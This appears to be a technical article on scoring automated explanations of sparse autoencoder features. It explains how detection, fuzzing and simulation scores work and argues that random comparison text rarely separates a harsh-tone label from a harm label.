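# Scoring automated feature explanations with tone-matched distractor examples

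## Feature labels, and how harsh tone gets confused with harm

Automated feature explanation is a technique from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. One language model writes a short description of a pattern that researchers have found inside another model. A scoring model then tests the description by using it to predict where the pattern will appear. Researchers automate this work because there are millions of patterns, far more than people could describe by hand. A weakness of the technique is that two different descriptions can predict almost equally well. This is likely with hostile text, because a description of how the text sounds and a description of what it is meant to do often pick out the same passages.

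### Activations, sparse autoencoders and features

A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, which it processes layer by layer before it produces words again. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Nobody can read them directly, because a single idea is spread over many numbers, each of which helps represent many ideas.

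A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list in a more readable form. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how strongly each of a very large number of units responds to a list of activations x, and sets any negative response to zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from those responses:

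x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of unit i, dᵢ is the fixed direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the units, so the network learns to use few units at a time. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million units, but on average fewer than 300 were active on each token (a word or piece of a word).

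Each of these units, called a feature, is active on a small share of text, and researchers hope that it stands for one pattern. Some features come close, such as one Templeton and colleagues found that responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. They named others "scam emails" and "sarcastic praise". The autoencoder supplies only strengths and directions, so those names come from people or language models that looked at the passages on which a feature was active and described what they had in common.

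Researchers disagree about how useful features are. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that single features did poorly at detecting harmful requests, and that their team would deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. The public website Neuronpedia hosts collections of them for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. In November 2026, its blog, *The Residual Stream*, reported 1.3 million community explanations.

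### How a feature gets its label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical labelling pipeline. To collect text, the researchers first ran a model over 10 million tokens and recorded where each feature was active. A passage where a feature was active is an activating text for that feature, and one where it was inactive can serve as comparison text for checking whether a label is too broad.

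A language model, called the explainer, then reads some of the activating texts and writes a label, which is a short plain-language explanation of what activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. They estimated that labelling costs $200 per million features, which is cheap enough to label every feature in an autoencoder.

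In the last step, the scorer, a language model, receives the label and a mixture of activating and comparison texts, with nothing to mark which are which. It uses the label to predict where the feature was active. Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores are calculated differently, but all of them are higher when the predictions are more accurate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same steps with two precautions. It uses separate articles for writing and testing each label, and it has two models from different companies each write labels and test the other's.

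An explainer's label depends heavily on which activating texts it sees. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues first used only the passages with the strongest activation, and the explainer wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. When they drew passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the label also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. A scorer using the wider label sorted passages with 93 percent accuracy, against 74 percent for the narrow one. Wider sampling can also make a label worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest passages produced a good label, but wider sampling produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance.

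A label can also fit everything the explainer saw and still be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature whose existing label was "third-person singular verbs". New texts written to match that label failed to activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "hates" is such a verb, the activating texts could not have exposed the mistake. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) notes that explainers often write labels that are too broad in this way.

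### Tone, topic and harm

Tone is how a text sounds (harsh, sarcastic, neutral, warm), regardless of what it says or aims at. Topic is what a text is about. Harm is any injury to someone that a text requests, advises or intends, including the loss of their savings. Five invented texts show how the three can vary independently, including a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords.

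| Text | Tone | Topic | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant review: "The soup tasted of dishwater, and the chef should be ashamed." | Harsh | Food | None |
| Phishing email: "Dear customer, kindly confirm your password below so that we can protect your account." | Courteous | Banking | Theft |
| Threat: "Park in my space again, you idiot, and I'll break your arm." | Harsh | Parking | Violence |
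| Recipe: "Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes, then stir in the lemon." | Neutral | Food | None |
| Poison-safety leaflet: "Drain cleaner can kill. Keep it locked away from children." | Neutral | Poison | None |

The review sounds like the threat, but only the threat is harmful. The phishing email is also harmful, though it is the most polite of the five texts. The leaflet is included because topic can be mistaken for harm as easily as tone can. It mentions poison, death and children, but its sole purpose is to prevent an injury. A feature that is active on the leaflet may well be responding to the subject of poison rather than harm.

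Real features raise the same difficulty. The passages that Templeton and colleagues print for their "scam emails" feature include both lines written like scam messages and remarks by people discussing such messages. The remarks share the topic but do no harm. Some labelling instructions explicitly guard against relying on topic. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells the judging model that similar sentence topics across the passages are not enough to support a label.

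The word "toxic" is common in this field and blurs the difference between tone and harm. Perspective API's *How it Works*, the documentation for Google's comment-scoring service, calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make people leave the conversation. That is close to a definition of harsh tone, and the service scores threats separately. (The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) The toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) also covers "seemingly neutral statements" that serve to marginalise or harm particular groups, so a calm sentence can be toxic under it. A reader can't tell from the name alone which of these meanings applies to the feature OpenAI calls "toxic persona".

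Insults are the hardest texts to classify because their tone and harm nearly coincide. In "you idiot", the harsh words themselves cause the hurt. A tester has to decide in advance whether hurt feelings count as harm, and write that decision down.

### Why both labels fit the same texts

People who threaten or abuse others usually do it in harsh words, and most ordinary text is neither harsh nor harmful. Exceptions such as polite phishing emails and savage restaurant reviews make up a small part of a general text collection. If a feature activates on hostile passages, most of its activating texts will therefore be both harsh and harmful, whether it responds to the tone or the harm.

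Looking only at the strongest activations probably makes this worse. Templeton and colleagues found a range of features for bias, hatred and slurs. The passages that activated them most were often blunt racist screeds, while weaker activations could, at least in some cases, correspond to subtler discrimination. If an explainer receives only the screeds, "hostile tone" and "intent to harm" are both fair summaries. The quieter passages that would count against the tone label activate the feature more weakly, so the explainer doesn't receive them.

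A scorer that works from similar passages cannot fix this. Suppose it applies each label perfectly to 200 passages, and the two labels lead to different answers on only six. Their accuracies can then differ by at most 6 in 200, or three percentage points. Real scorers also make mistakes, and a few mistakes are enough to hide or reverse a gap of that size.

The true description of a feature may also be neither label. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to Smith and colleagues, imagined a feature for "schmarmful intent", a concept that correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it but is still different. The commenter thought that interpretability researchers should care about the model's own concept, even where it matches no human one. That is a reasonable aim for someone who wants to predict the model, but someone who wants to catch harmful requests needs to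 know where the two concepts differ.

### What hangs on the choice

People decide how to use a feature based on its label. In *Less is Enough* (2026), a language model receives a feature's name and some sample passages, and judges whether the feature could help show that a user's intention is toxic. Suppose a feature that follows harsh tone passes such a check under the name "harmful intent", and an engineer builds a monitor on it to watch for dangerous requests. The monitor will miss a politely worded phishing email and flag a harsh but harmless message about soup.

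Tools that read text directly already miss harm in mild language and flag harsh language that is harmless. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) studied a chatbot in China whose replies got low average toxicity and insult scores from Perspective, but a manual check of replies that had upset users found jokes that echoed or validated what people had written about self-harm. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a model that flagged only about 5 percent of the posts that people had marked as non-toxic (32 of 654). The largest group of these errors, 13 posts, criticized AI products or companies in profane or strong words. *Moderating Harm* (2025) describes both problems in content moderation generally, where subtle abuse is missed and emotional language is flagged even when it is supportive.

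Detectors that read activations can fail far more badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of several open models to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98 percent on prompts from the same datasets, but the classifiers caught only 0 to 43 percent of harmful requests from two new collections. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Wang and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned phrasing and trigger words. Those are not quite the same as tone, and the classifiers used many activations, whereas a monitor built on one feature would use a single number. But confusing harsh tone with harm is the same kind of mistake, because it also relies on a surface property that accompanied harm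 in the training data.

Smith and colleagues got a much better result from the same kind of classifier, which stayed nearly perfect on unfamiliar prompts. Their data may explain much of the difference. They had removed formatting quirks that distinguished the harmful prompts, and they included harmful prompts that looked innocent and innocent prompts that looked harmful, so appearance was a poor guide to intent. Single features from a sparse autoencoder did much worse on this task and failed to fit even the training examples, which is a reason to be cautious about any one feature with "harm" in its label.

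Choosing between two labels requires texts that fit one but not the other. Templeton and colleagues chose such texts by hand for a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in a computer program, where both "typo" and "error in code" fitted. The feature was inactive on misspellings in ordinary English prose but active on correctly spelled code that divides by zero, so a handful of well-chosen examples was enough to rule out "typo".

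Tone and harm are harder to separate than spelling and programming errors, and automated pipelines label far too many features for anyone to examine each one this way. Can a tester distinguish a tone label from a harm label using only the usual scores, and if not, what texts must the tester add?

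## How detection, fuzzing and simulation scores are computed

The three usual scores differ in what the scorer predicts. In detection, it predicts whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activation on every token. These differences matter for tone and harm, which are usually properties of a whole passage, while a feature may be active on only one or two of its words.

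### Detection

In detection, the scorer receives the label and some unmarked passages, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. EleutherAI introduced this score, together with fuzzing, in a July 2024 blog post. In the version that Paulo and colleagues describe, the scorer reads five shuffled passages at a time and returns a one or zero for each. Because the scorer doesn't have to find the word that activates the feature, a label can score well by describing the right kind of passage, even if it is wrong about the word.

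The scorer also has to decide how loosely to read the label, and the solved examples in the prompt give little guidance. One has a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The answer key accepts a passage about a tackle and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end, though none of these players is a tight end. A label such as "hostile tone" is just as open to interpretation, since a sarcastic thank-you might or might not count.

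EleutherAI tested each label on 50 activating texts and 20 comparison texts. With such uneven numbers, ordinary accuracy is misleading, because a scorer that answered yes every time would be right on 50 of 70 passages, or 71 percent. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP/P + TN/N)

P is the number of active cases, and TP (true positives) is how many of them the scorer gets right. N and TN (true negatives) are the same counts for inactive cases. If the scorer says yes to 40 of the 50 activating texts and no to 18 of the 20 comparison texts, the score is ½ × (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.85. Answering yes every time gives ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50, the same score that random guessing gives on average.

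The two rates correspond to two kinds of bad label, those that are too broad and those that are too narrow. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the label is "the word stop", the scorer will accept passages where the feature is inactive, while the narrower label "stop after don't" will make it miss the cases with "won't".

Most labels score well below 1. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 for labels written by Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.51 for random labels.

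### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the label fits them. Suppose a feature is active on "idiot" in the threat "Park in my space again, you idiot, and I'll break your arm." Marking "idiot" produces a correct case, while marking "space" produces an incorrect one. In their prompt, Paulo and colleagues tell the scorer to accept a passage only if every marked token fits the label, and warn that all of the passages may be correct, or none. The score is again balanced accuracy.

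Researchers create incorrect examples in two ways. One is to mark the wrong tokens in activating texts, as EleutherAI did in its 2024 post. It took seven texts from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, 70 in all. It marked the active tokens in five of each seven texts and inactive tokens in the other two. The number of wrong marks matched the average number of marked tokens per text.

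According to its *eleuther_fuzz* page, Neuronpedia creates the wrong cases by marking random tokens in 100 texts where the feature is inactive, in the same proportion as in the activating texts. The correct cases are 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range.

EleutherAI's method takes the correct and wrong cases from the same kind of passage, equally harsh and harmful, so the scorer can only tell them apart by looking at the words. In Neuronpedia's method, the passages differ too, so a scorer with the label "hostile tone" can reject a random word in a gardening article because the article isn't hostile. This makes the task more like detection.

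EleutherAI's version is harder. Suppose a scorer accepts 45 of the 50 correctly marked texts but rejects only 8 of the 20 wrongly marked ones. Its score is ½ × (0.90 + 0.40) = 0.65. When EleutherAI's researchers inspected individual features, they found that the scorer failed badly on wrongly marked texts, and they suspected the task was too hard for it. A tone label probably adds to the difficulty. In the threat about the parking space, a scorer could reasonably accept "space" as an example of hostile tone, because the whole sentence is hostile.

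In Neuronpedia's version of fuzzing, the position of the marked tokens can reveal the correct answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of the small model GPT-2. The feature's strongest token was exactly in the middle of 91.3 percent of the activating texts, while the marks in inactive texts almost never fell there. Ignoring the label and answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored these runs.

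The runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. But a rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969, and it doesn't depend on the positions of the wrong marks, the least certain part of the reconstruction. Chen found no sign that the language models had used the middle-token clue, though only 16 cases per model could have revealed it. Even so, a high fuzzing score on such data is weak evidence that the label is good. A scorer that relied on the clues would give similar scores to any two labels tested on the same cases, hiding any real difference between them.

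### Simulation

Simulation is the oldest of the three scores. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced it at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and William Saunders devised the original method. The team applied it to neurons, the model's built-in units, rather than to sparse autoencoder features. GPT-4 wrote and scored labels for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

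The true activations first go onto a simple scale. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes, Bills and colleagues set negative values to zero, scaled the rest to run from 0 to 10, and rounded them to whole numbers. The scorer, which they called the simulator, then reads the label and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token of a new text. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p:

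r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

The sums run over every token in every passage, and ā and p̄ are the averages over those tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The score depends only on this pattern, so doubling every prediction or adding 3 to each doesn't change it.

Suppose we have two short passages, "Move, lazy idiot" and "Thanks, dear Anna", and a feature that is active only on the word "idiot". The table gives invented predictions for two labels.

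| Token | True activation | Prediction from "insulting words" | Prediction from "hostile tone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| , | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| lazy | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| idiot | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Thanks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "insulting words", the average activation is 1 and the average prediction is 1.5. The numerator is 52 and the two sums of squares are 56 and 62, so r = 52 / √(56 × 62) ≈ 0.88. For "hostile tone", the same steps give r = 16 / √(56 × 32) ≈ 0.38. In detection, both labels would earn a perfect score, because each fits the first passage and not the second. The simulation score is lower for "hostile tone" only because the scorer spread its prediction over the whole passage. If a tone label and a harm label get different simulation scores, this may likewise be because one of them points to particular words more clearly.

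Chen separates these two sources of success with an exact formula:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The "hostile tone" predictions don't vary within a passage, so η̂ is 1 and the first term disappears. The passage averages match perfectly, so r_b is also 1, which leaves r = η = √(8/56) ≈ 0.38, as before.

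The second term can be large in real data. For 400 of the GPT-2 neurons, Chen calculated the score of a predictor that used only each passage's true average activation. It averaged 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. One reason the term can be large is the choice of texts. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that neurons are rarely active, so a random sample contains few useful examples. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of the most strongly activating passages and random ones. A scorer can do fairly well on such a mixture just by telling the two groups apart.

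Simulation also takes a lot of compute. In the simplest method, the model writes out its prediction for each token in turn. A method that needs less compute processes the whole text at once and takes the model's probabilities for the numbers 0 to 10 at each token. The prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities, so equal chances of 0 and 8 give a prediction of 4. Paulo and colleagues note that providers of the leading closed models don't reveal the probabilities this method needs.

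Even a perfect correlation would not prove that a label is right. Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding test, ablation scoring, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This took too much compute for routine use, and they found correlation a reasonable substitute. But OpenAI warned that a high-scoring label could still do very poorly on text unlike the text used for scoring, because the label describes only a correlation. Polite threats and savage but harmless reviews are probably unlike the scoring text.

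### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues calculated all three scores for 800 labels of features in Google's Gemma 2 9B model, using 100 activating and 100 comparison texts per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. They then compared the scores by Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the labels. The correlation was 0.75 for fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 for fuzzing and detection, and 0.44 for detection and simulation. This pattern fits the design of the scores, since fuzzing and simulation both depend on individual words and detection does not.

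They also had people rate labels on a four-point scale, where the lowest rating meant the label was unrelated to the text and the highest meant it fully described the active tokens. The table shows how closely each score followed these ratings and how much it cost to compute with Llama at the prices of the time.

| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
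| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Simulation, whole text at once | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | Not given separately | $18,700 |

Simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two scores and agreed with human judgement no better. The ratings covered only 81 labels, so the difference between 0.59 and 0.60 is not meaningful, and fuzzing's lead is uncertain. The description of the highest rating also mentions active tokens, which may favour fuzzing. More importantly, such ratings cannot show whether "hostile tone" or "intent to harm" is the right label when the example is a violent threat, because both fit it.

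Cases where the scores disagree show what each one misses. One Gemma feature's label described verbs that connect a subject to further information, "often in a formal or descriptive tone". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature was typically active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento…". Marking "is" let the scorer identify it as the right kind of verb and answer correctly. Without the marks, the scorer rejected those sentences and accepted others where the feature was inactive, including one about the neuroscientist Jack Gallant.

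Paulo and colleagues conclude that the label was specific about the words but too vague about the context. Verbs of this kind occur in almost any English passage, so in detection the scorer could rely on little except the tone, which didn't help. In fuzzing, it could ignore the tone. A high fuzzing score may therefore reflect only one part of a label. For example, "insults in a hostile tone" could score well because of "insults" alone.

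Fuzzing and simulation scores can also differ. A label about web addresses containing query parameters (the part that requests specific data from a page) scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer only had to recognise that the marked text belonged to a web address, but for simulation it had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature, and it couldn't tell that from the label.

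Small changes in procedure also affect the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reworded labels without changing their meaning and scored them again. It measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation comes from lasting differences between features. In the two models tested, the correlation was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection and 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. A gap in fuzzing scores between "hostile tone" and "intent to harm" could therefore come from the wording of the labels.

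Detection was the most stable score overall, but its intraclass correlation was only 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other when van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random set of activating texts. Two labels for the same feature therefore need to be scored on the same passages, or the choice of passages may affect the scores more than the labels do.

### Versions in use in 2026

Researchers still use all three scores in 2026, but they calculate them in different ways. EleutherAI's delphi library offers all three, though the example command on its project page, *Automated Interpretability*, runs only detection. Delphi reports an F1 score, which combines the share of active cases found with the share of yes answers that were right. It also gives the counts of right and wrong answers, so a tester can calculate balanced accuracy.

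Chen found two problems in the current version of delphi. In fuzzing, every inactive text has a mark at the same position, and activating texts rarely do, so a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. The second problem is that 10 of each feature's 50 test examples were also given to the explainer. A fair test needs held-out text, which plays no part in writing or revising the label.

Neuronpedia runs fuzzing with a modified copy of delphi's predecessor. SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, uses detection on 21-token passages. These passages have no marks, so they cannot reveal the answer the way fuzzing cases can.

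Other researchers keep the task but change the scoring formula. For detection and fuzzing, van der Ben and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which for detection is the chance that a random activating text gets a higher rating than a random inactive one. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses detection with four active and four inactive passages of 128 tokens. It takes the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two groups, which is pulled towards the lower rate. If the scorer gets all four active passages right but only two of the inactive ones, balanced accuracy is 0.75 and the harmonic mean is 0.67. A scorer that labels every passage active gets a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and a harmonic mean of zero.

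Simulation is still used for neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores its labels by the Pearson correlation on held-out text, much as Bills and colleagues did. Chen's results suggest that simulation can still show whether a scorer uses the label. On passages cut at random points to make position uninformative, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features.

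Scores from these versions can't be compared with each other. A tester comparing a tone label with a harm label has to use the same scorer, passages and formula for both. Most pipelines pick inactive passages at random, which makes them easy to reject under either label, but delphi can instead search for inactive passages close in meaning to the activating ones.

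## Why random comparison text rarely separates a tone label from a harm label

Suppose a feature responds only to harsh tone, but an explainer has labelled it "harmful". Detection should expose the mistake, but how clearly it does so depends on how often harshness and harm coincide in the passages the scorer reads.

### The gap between the right label and the wrong one

Let q be the share of the feature's activating texts that are harmful as well as harsh, and r the share of comparison texts that are harmful. The feature is inactive on the comparison texts, so any harmful ones must be mild in tone, such as a polite phishing email.

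Now imagine a perfect scorer, which applies any label without mistakes. Given the label "harmful", it says yes to the harmful activating texts and therefore gets a share q of the active cases right. It says no to the harmless comparison texts and gets a share 1 − r of the inactive cases right. Balanced accuracy is the average of these shares:

balanced accuracy of "harmful" = (q + 1 − r) / 2

With the correct label, "harsh tone", the same scorer makes no mistakes and earns 1. The gap between the labels is therefore:

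gap = (1 − q + r) / 2

If q is 0.90 and r is 0.01, the wrong label scores 0.945 and the gap is 0.055. In one of the main experiments by Paulo and colleagues, the middle half of detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85, so a tester who tried only "harmful" would count it among the best labels in the collection.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the activating texts. The 10 percent of them that are harsh but harmless contribute (1 − q)/2, or 0.05. The comparison texts contribute r/2, or 0.005, because only one in a hundred is harmful and could produce a false positive.

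A small test may not include any harmful text. Van der Ben and colleagues scored detection with 10 randomly chosen inactive sentences per feature. If 1 percent of sentences are harmful, about 90 percent of such sets contain no harmful sentences, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. With 100 sentences per set, about 37 percent would still contain none.

The gap therefore depends mainly on q. The table keeps r at 0.01 and assumes a perfect scorer.

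| Share of activating texts that are harmful (q) | Score of "harmful" | Gap to "harsh tone" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.255 |
| 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.105 |
| 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.055 |
| 0.95 | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

The choice of activating texts can change q. A test that uses only the strongest activations will probably have a higher q, and a smaller gap, than one that samples the whole range.

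The same formula covers the opposite mistake, where the feature responds to harm but the label is "harsh tone". Here q is the share of activating texts that are harsh, and r is the share of comparison texts that are harsh. The values may differ, but the gap again shrinks as harm and harsh tone occur together more often.

If two labels fit the same texts, detection cannot distinguish them, though activation strength sometimes can. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tested this on 80 synthetic features, each with one correct and one incorrect label. Both labels correctly identified which scenes activated the feature, but the incorrect one reversed which of two active scenes activated it more strongly. DAME, a strength-based method, selected the correct label more often than binary detection did, by 42 percentage points with credit for ties, and led a version of fuzzing by 76 points. Strength might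 also help with hostile text if a feature is more active on harsh threats than on equally serious polite ones, but the tester would still need polite threats to see the difference.

### How scorer mistakes hide the gap

Real scorers misread labels and passages. Suppose a scorer gives the opposite of the correct answer on a random share e of texts, whichever label it is using. The right label then scores 1 − e. With the wrong label, the scorer says yes to an active text either because the text is harmful and it reads it correctly, or because the text is harmless and it misreads it. The share of active cases it gets right is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. The same reasoning for inactive cases gives (1 − r)(1 − e) + re, and subtracting the average of the two from 1 − e leaves:

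gap = (1 − 2e) × (1 − q + r) / 2

With mistakes on 20 percent of texts, "harsh tone" scores 0.80 and "harmful" scores 0.767. The original gap of 0.055 has shrunk to 0.033.

Chance can easily hide a difference of that size. With 100 activating and 100 comparison texts, the gap has a standard error (its typical random error) of about 0.04 if the scorer's mistakes on the two labels are independent. The wrong label would then score higher about one time in five. Shrinking the standard error to half the gap would take about 620 texts of each kind, or about 18,000 if q were 0.99.

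More text averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the scorer is better at applying one label than the other. Tone may be harder to judge than harm, for example when a writer is sarcastic. Suppose the scorer misjudges tone in 10 percent of texts and harm in only 4 percent. If "harsh tone" then scores 0.90 and "harmful" scores 0.909, the wrong label scores higher, and a larger sample of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in it.

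### Why rare features make it worse

The difficulty extends beyond tone and harm. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined 18 scoring formulas and found that many give almost the same score when a label is made much too broad.

They illustrate the problem with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. Their six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits all three pets, so it has perfect recall (the share of active cases that a label fits). But it also fits the other three pictures, so its precision (the share of cases fitting the label that are active) is only one half. The label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of two thirds.

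Oikarinen and colleagues turned these faults into two checks. Both begin with a correct list of which inputs fit a label:

- The missing-labels check removes each input from the list with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels check adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A good formula should give the altered list a lower score. A formula passed if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90 percent of cases. The checks covered vision and language models, and simulated neurons whose activations matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real models.

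| Formula | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five formulas passed both checks: F1, Pearson correlation on uniformly sampled inputs, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the number of cases that both fit the label and are active, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions), and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall). Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual choices for detection, failed the extra-labels check. So did correlation on a mixture of the strongest and random inputs, which Bills and colleagues used to score many of their labels.

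Rarity explains most of the failures. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of all texts. Doubling the list of texts that fit a correct label makes it wrongly include a share p/(1 − p) of the inactive texts. Balanced accuracy therefore falls by half of that:

fall in balanced accuracy = p / [2(1 − p)]

The score falls by 0.056 for a feature active on 10 percent of texts, but by only 0.0005 for one active on 0.1 percent, which is too small to count in the check. F1 falls much further. The feature is active on half of the texts that fit the doubled list, so precision is 0.5, recall is still 1, and F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 however rare the feature is.

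Sparse autoencoder features are usually rare. Paulo and colleagues report that most were active in less than 0.1 percent of their data. For a harsh-tone feature, the label "harmful" is also worse than one that is only too broad, because it leaves out harsh but harmless texts as well as including mild but harmful ones.

In a collection of one million texts where this feature is active on 1,000, the earlier values of q and r mean that "harmful" fits 900 of the active texts and 9,990 of the others. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.945, but its precision is 8 percent and its F1 is 0.15, compared with an F1 of 1 for "harsh tone". The wrong label would therefore be easy to identify from F1 scores computed over the whole collection.

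Scoring the same texts with F1 instead of balanced accuracy makes little difference. In a test with 100 activating and 100 random comparison texts, the label "harmful" correctly covers 90 active texts and wrongly covers about one inactive text, so its F1 is 0.94, almost the same as its balanced accuracy. F1 reveals that a label is too broad only when inactive texts are as common in the test as in the collection, or when the tester weights them to match.

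Scoring the whole collection is rarely practical. At the prices Paulo and colleagues used, running detection on a million texts would cost about $59 per feature, compared with about half a cent for 100 texts. The scorer would also have to be extremely accurate. If it misapplied either label on 1 percent of texts, its mistakes on inactive texts would outnumber the active texts, and F1 would be 0.17 for "harsh tone" and 0.08 for "harmful".

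Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the formulas on units whose function they knew, such as the final-layer neurons that represent a model's answers. They measured how reliably each formula scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. The correlation formula averaged 0.88 with uniform sampling but 0.66 on a mixture of 25 strongly activating and 25 random inputs. The small sample may account for part of that drop, but the result suggests that the choice of texts can matter as much as the formula.

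### Harder comparison text

Paulo and colleagues themselves warn against relying on random comparison text. It is so varied that it rarely contains the word that activates the feature, so it cannot show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in a certain context. For example, one EleutherAI feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Few random passages contain "stop", so the test penalizes the overly broad label "the word stop" very little.

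One suggested way to find counterexamples is to use similar features. Cosine similarity measures how closely two features' decoder directions align. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. A tester could find a feature whose decoder direction is close to the tested feature's, then collect passages where the similar feature is active and the tested one is not. These passages should resemble the tested feature's activating texts much more than random passages do.

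Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, started from sentences rather than features. They used similarity to find inactive sentences close to the activating ones, and concluded that existing labels tend to be too broad and that close sentences are more effective at proving them wrong. They also developed an explainer that refines a label step by step and builds it from separate components. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, describes the fault they identified as a recall bias, in which detection rewards a label for covering the active cases but penalises it too little for covering others.

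*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* scores each label against 50 random inactive passages and, separately, against up to 50 harder passages, where a feature with a similar direction is active. The score is AUROC (also called AUC), the share of pairs of one active and one inactive passage in which the scorer rates the active passage higher, with ties counting as half.

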